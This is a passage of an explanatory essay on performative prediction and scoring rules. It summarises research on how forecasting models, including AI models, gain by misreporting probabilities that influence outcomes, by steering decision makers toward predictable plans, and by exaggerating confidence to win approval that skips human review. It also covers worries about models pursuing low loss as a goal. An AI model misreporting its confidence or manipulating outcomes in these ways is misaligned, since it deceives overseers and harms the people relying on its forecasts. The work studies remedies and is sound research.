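| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1p, so the best report is 0, although the chance of a run is then 0.2. In an ordinary forecast the entropy is fixed, so the forecaster can only reduce the penalty for misreporting. Here she can also reduce the entropy by making a run less likely. Reporting 0 instead of 0.4 lowers the entropy by 0.08 and raises the misreporting penalty by 0.04. Under the log loss, the best report is about 0.18, which makes the chance of a run 0.29.

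To see how general this is, write f(p) for the chance that results from a report of p. The slope f′(p) measures how strongly the report influences the event. In Savage's picture, the expected loss is the height at f(p) of the tangent that touches the arch H at p:

H(p) + H′(p) [f(p) − p]

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of this expression is zero there, which gives

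p − f(p) = f′(p) H′(p) / H″(p)

The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or lies at the top of the arch, where H′ is zero. An honest report is therefore optimal only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never both honest and strictly between 0 and 1. They also show that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases where there is only one honest report and the world dampens the forecast's influence.

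### How large the error can be

Under the Brier loss, the right side of the equation is f′(p)(p − ½). If a higher report raises the chance of the event, the best report is therefore further from one half than the true chance. The error is at most half the slope f′(p), so if each additional percentage point in the report raises the chance by 0.2 points, the report can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. The error reaches 10 points, for example, when the honest report is 12.5 percent, because the best report is then 0 and the event has a 10 percent chance.

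Oesterheld and colleagues found that the error reaches this limit for slopes up to 0.5. With steeper slopes the error shrinks again, because the chance follows the report more closely and the report can't go below 0 or above 1. Influence in the opposite direction can do less harm. For example, if reporting a probability p of a traffic jam makes the actual probability 0.8 − 0.5p, the honest report is 0.533 and the one with the best expected score is 0.525.

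If there are only two outcomes and the developer knows a limit on the slope, she can make the error as small as she likes by using a different scoring rule. For example, the arch H(r) = −exp(Kr) makes H′/H″ equal to 1/K everywhere. With K = 50, the best report in the bank example is 0.42 and the resulting chance is 0.41.

However, this rule penalizes a small error at a probability of two thirds about 4,000 times as much as an equal error at one half, so a model trained on it might learn little about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this unevenness, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

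To estimate typical errors, they simulated forecasts scored with the Brier rule, for five outcomes whose probabilities depended linearly on the report. They drew 1,000 such dependencies at random and solved 948 of them within the time limit. The average distance between the best report and the distribution it produced was 0.100, roughly the error from overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. The distance exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. Random dependencies may be much stronger or weaker than the influence of real forecasts, so these figures show only that large errors don't require a contrived example.

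There can also be several honest reports. In another version of the bank example, Oesterheld and colleagues choose a curve for which reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 each match the probability they produce. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss discourages the uncertain forecast but gives an honest forecaster no reason to prefer a probable rescue to a probable collapse.

### Forecasts used to choose an action

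Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, observes that a forecast changes the outcome through people's reactions to it. A developer could therefore ask for a separate forecast for each possible reaction, such as the chance of a bank run with central bank support and the chance without it. Once the reaction is fixed, the forecast has no further influence on the outcome, but the forecaster can still influence which reaction people choose.

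Suppose a manager is choosing between plan A, which would succeed with probability 0.5, and plan B, which would succeed with probability 0.25. She asks a forecaster for each plan's probability of success, chooses the plan with the higher forecast, and grades only that forecast because she never observes how the other plan would have turned out. If the forecaster is honest about both plans, she chooses plan A and his expected log loss is 0.693. If he reports 0.2 for plan A and is honest about plan B, she chooses plan B and his expected loss is 0.562. He gets a lower expected loss by steering her to the worse plan because its outcome is easier to predict. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is one forecaster and the manager always picks the plan that looks best.

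Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each one by his own loss minus the average loss of the others. For each plan, the manager believes the more favorable forecast. If both forecasters report 0.2 for plan A, which is too low, the manager picks plan B and they tie. Either one could do better by reporting 0.5 for plan A, because the manager would then choose A and he would beat his rival by 0.22 on average. Exaggeration also fails, because if one forecaster reports 0.9 for plan B, the manager chooses it and a rival who reports 0.25 beats him by 1.19 on average.

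Choosing a more predictable plan lowers both forecasters' losses by the same amount, so neither gains on the other. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the forecasters are honest about the best plan and the manager chooses it. Among rules that treat outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only those with this zero-sum form guarantee this. Forecasts for plans the manager rejects may still be inaccurate, since no one grades them. She can get honest forecasts for some of those plans by occasionally choosing them at random, without ever risking a plan she considers unacceptable.

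The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows much more than his rival about plan B, he might gain by steering the manager towards it, because his advantage over his rival is largest there. The list of plans also has to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about the dishes, so a forecast can still affect what he orders.

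Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately included the prediction's effect on the decision in the gradient. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results kept improving.

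Competition also reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned it. Pitting the model against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as leaving the effect on decisions out of the gradient. A version that randomly changed the network to produce two different predictions worked faster. Hudson suggests that this version led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. These results support the theory, but the environment is small, and because the experiment built in the incentive to manipulate, it doesn't show how often ordinary training would create one.

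### Bonuses for approval

A report can also benefit its author without affecting the outcome. Suppose a coding model may change a program without human review if its stated confidence is at least 0.8. Its reward is minus the Brier loss, plus 0.04 for approval. If its true chance of success is p, stating 0.8 instead of p raises its expected loss by (0.8 − p)². When p = 0.7, the exaggeration adds 0.01 to the expected loss but brings the 0.04 reward for approval. Any model with p between 0.6 and 0.8 gains by reporting 0.8, so the overseer approves many changes that she meant to send for review.

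*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proposes raising the approval threshold until a model at the intended threshold would lose as much by exaggerating as it would gain from approval. Under the Brier loss, the new threshold is the intended one plus the square root of the bonus, which here is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. A model with a chance of 0.7 would now add 0.09 to its expected loss to gain a bonus of 0.04, so it reports 0.7 and the overseer rejects it. A model with a chance of 0.85 adds only 0.0225, so it reports 1.0 and she approves it. At exactly 0.8, the model does equally well with either report.

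This example uses the largest bonus the method allows under the Brier loss. The table shows the bar for other bonuses when the overseer wants to approve only chances of 0.8 or more.

| Bonus | Lowest chance that gains from a bar of 0.8, Brier loss | Corrected bar, Brier loss | Corrected bar, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | none | 0.93 |

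With a bonus of 0.09 and the Brier loss, a model with a chance of 0.75 would claim certainty to get approval, and the overseer cannot set a bar above 1.0 to exclude it. She could instead approve reports of 1.0 only four times in nine, which would reduce the average value of claiming certainty to 0.04. Only models with a chance of at least 0.8 would then claim certainty, but she would turn down more than half of them. Under the log loss, a suitable bar always exists because claiming certainty when the chance is below 1 has an infinite expected loss. If the developer clips the stated confidence, as many do, a suitable bar may not exist for large bonuses.

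Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a corrected bar sorts models perfectly under any strictly proper rule if the bonus is not too large. To set the bar, the overseer needs to know the rule, her own threshold and the value of approval relative to accuracy, but not how common each level of competence is. The probability of approval can also rise gradually with the report. With a bonus of 0.01 and the Brier loss, for example, it can rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.85 to 1 at 0.90. If the line is slightly less steep, the overseer's loss grows only with the cube of the shortfall in slope.

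An overseer can't get both perfect sorting and honest reports from an approval rule alone. If she approves each change with a probability equal to the stated confidence, then under the Brier loss and a bonus of 0.04 for approval, nearly every report is too high by 0.02, which is easy to correct. But she also approves changes from a model with an even chance of failure about half the time. Lovén and Tarkoma show that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the best approval rule is not a straight line, so the overseer causes the misreporting by choosing the rule that serves her best.

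A corrected bar is enough if the number is used only to decide on approval. It is harmful if someone else relies on the number, such as a doctor who reads a model's confidence in a diagnosis. In the example, the model reports 1.0 for every chance from 0.8 to 1, so the doctor can't tell these chances apart. To get honest reports, the developer would have to subtract the value of approval from the reward. That is simple if she added the bonus herself, but harder if approval raises the reward indirectly, for instance because the model is rewarded for finishing tasks and needs approval to finish them. She may not know the size of such an indirect bonus, and then she can't calculate the corrected bar either.

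### An experiment with a language model

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, tested approval bonuses with Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. They sampled up to 32 responses per task and measured each one's confidence from the average log probability of its tokens. Each response's score was its negative Brier loss, plus a bonus if its confidence reached a threshold. A program then selected the response with the highest score.

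Without a bonus, selecting from 32 responses halved the Brier loss compared with a single response. A bonus with four times the weight of the Brier loss raised the selected responses' Brier loss by 41 percent. With a threshold of 0.7, on tasks where the model's usual accuracy was below 0.7, 65.8 percent of the selected responses had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6 percent of single responses. Two other model families gave similar results.

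In this experiment, a selection program with access to the correct answers and the bonus picked the highest-scoring response from a fixed set, and the model learned nothing. The results therefore confirm that the combined score favors exaggeration, but they do not show whether training would teach a model to exaggerate.

Lovén and colleagues prove that if a model's reports vary symmetrically around their average, as in a bell curve, the average reinforcement learning update under the Brier loss pushes an honest model towards higher reports. This happens because some reports reach the threshold for the bonus by chance. A model with a chance of 0.65 that reports 0.70 incurs a small penalty and gets no bonus, so training can reinforce the exaggeration only after a report happens to reach 0.80. If the model's reports hardly vary, it may stay nearly honest for a long time.

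### Past outcomes and live outcomes

The weather forecaster knows how her employer will grade her and can choose her report accordingly. The behavior that a model's loss encourages depends on how the training program uses the loss.

In instruction tuning, the outcome is a token that a demonstrator wrote before the model predicted it. No prediction can change that token, so an update can only move the model's probabilities closer to what occurred. The same holds for forecasting models trained on resolved events. If a bank run has already happened, for example, a report that would have calmed the bank's customers gets no credit for preventing it.

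Even live outcomes don't always reward influence. Suppose a developer publishes the model's report p in the bank example, waits for the outcome y, and then applies the ordinary gradient of the Brier loss, 2(p − y). On average this is

2[p − f(p)] = 2[p − (0.2 + 0.5p)] = p − 0.4

which is zero at the honest report. The calculation treats the outcome as given, although the report helped to cause it. The derivative of the full expected loss, 0.2 + 0.1p, is 0.1 everywhere and would push the report down to 0. The two differ because the ordinary gradient leaves out the report's effect on the chance of a run.

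Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to honest reports under suitable conditions. The simplest is to publish a report, measure how often the event occurs, use that frequency as the next report and repeat. Starting from 0, the reports are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. In their example with three honest reports, the same procedure ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above 0.6. The starting point therefore determines whether the procedure leads to rescue or collapse, and the training doesn't favor either outcome.

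Reinforcement learning can reward influence because it compares the results of different reports. Suppose the model reports 0.1 on some days and 0.5 on others, and the newspaper publishes each report. The average Brier loss is 0.21 when the model reports 0.1 and 0.25 when it reports 0.5, so training pushes the model toward 0.1, although the honest report is 0.4. The program doesn't need information about how the forecast affects the bank's customers.

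Choosing between whole models has the same effect. If a developer deploys one model that always reports 0 and another that reports 0.4, and keeps the one with the lower loss, she keeps the less honest model. Hudson mentions two ways this selection can happen, economic competition and population-based training, in which developers train many models at once and copy the more successful ones. For population-based training, Hudson cites a 2020 paper by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike on hidden incentives for models to change the data they will later face.

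How a program compares rewards also matters. If all the responses in a GRPO group forecast the same event and the program grades them against its single outcome, each reward minus the group average is proportional to a forecaster's score under Hudson's zero-sum rule. Subtracting the average then largely cancels the gain from making the event easier for every response to predict. The gain doesn't cancel if each response leads to its own outcome, as when a model carries out a task several times.

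A developer can also ask for forecasts of what would happen if no one read them. Oesterheld and colleagues trace this approach to earlier work on AI systems that only answer questions. For example, the developer could withhold a random tenth of the forecasts and grade only those, so that the graded forecasts can't affect their outcomes. But the published forecasts then describe what would have happened without them, which may differ from what happens once people have read them.

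### Low loss as a goal

A model trained only on past events might still try to influence outcomes later if it had learned to pursue low loss as a goal. This worry is common in discussions of advanced prediction systems, and its best-known illustration is Abram Demski's 2019 LessWrong story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*.

Two models can learn to forecast equally well from past data but choose their reports differently. One reports the chance of an event given the evidence. The other works out what would happen after each possible report and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. For a past event with a chance of 0.7, both would report 0.7, because no report could change the outcome. They receive the same loss, so the data can't distinguish them. But in the bank example, the first could settle on 0.4, while the second would report 0.

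Hudson argues that the second kind of model might arise if a model learns to search through possible predictions and compare their expected scores, or if developers build in such a search. Even a model trained only on historical data could apply this search after deployment, when its predictions do have effects. Reinforcement learning on other tasks could make this more likely, since it rewards models for choosing actions by their consequences. The possible harm grows with the model's influence. Hudson, citing a 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and others on predictive models, gives the extreme example that a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one.

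The opposing argument is that a low loss explains why training kept certain parameters, but the resulting model need not represent a low loss or aim for it. To forecast past events, a model has to connect evidence with outcomes. Also calculating the effects of its own reports would take up capacity without improving those forecasts, so training gives a model that does this no advantage to offset its greater complexity. After deployment, usually nobody grades the answers or updates the parameters, so there is no loss.

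Representing its own influence would not by itself give a model this goal. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John Maxwell (2019) considers a predictor whose world model may include the predictor itself as just another thing that seems to make accurate predictions. It could predict that its published forecast will frighten a bank's customers and take this into account, as it would with a newspaper's forecast, without choosing its report to cause that effect.

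Neither argument shows what a particular model will do. The mathematical results in this section assume an agent that already seeks the best expected score, and Lovén and colleagues state that their model describes the incentives in training, not literally how a language model thinks. Hudson's experiments don't show what a particular model will do either, because the training program itself calculated how predictions affected decisions. A more direct test would be to train a model only on past events and then ask it for forecasts that visibly change their own outcomes. If its reports moved away from the honest value in the direction that lowers the expected loss, and moved differently when the developer described a different scoring rule, that would be evidence that it pursues the score.
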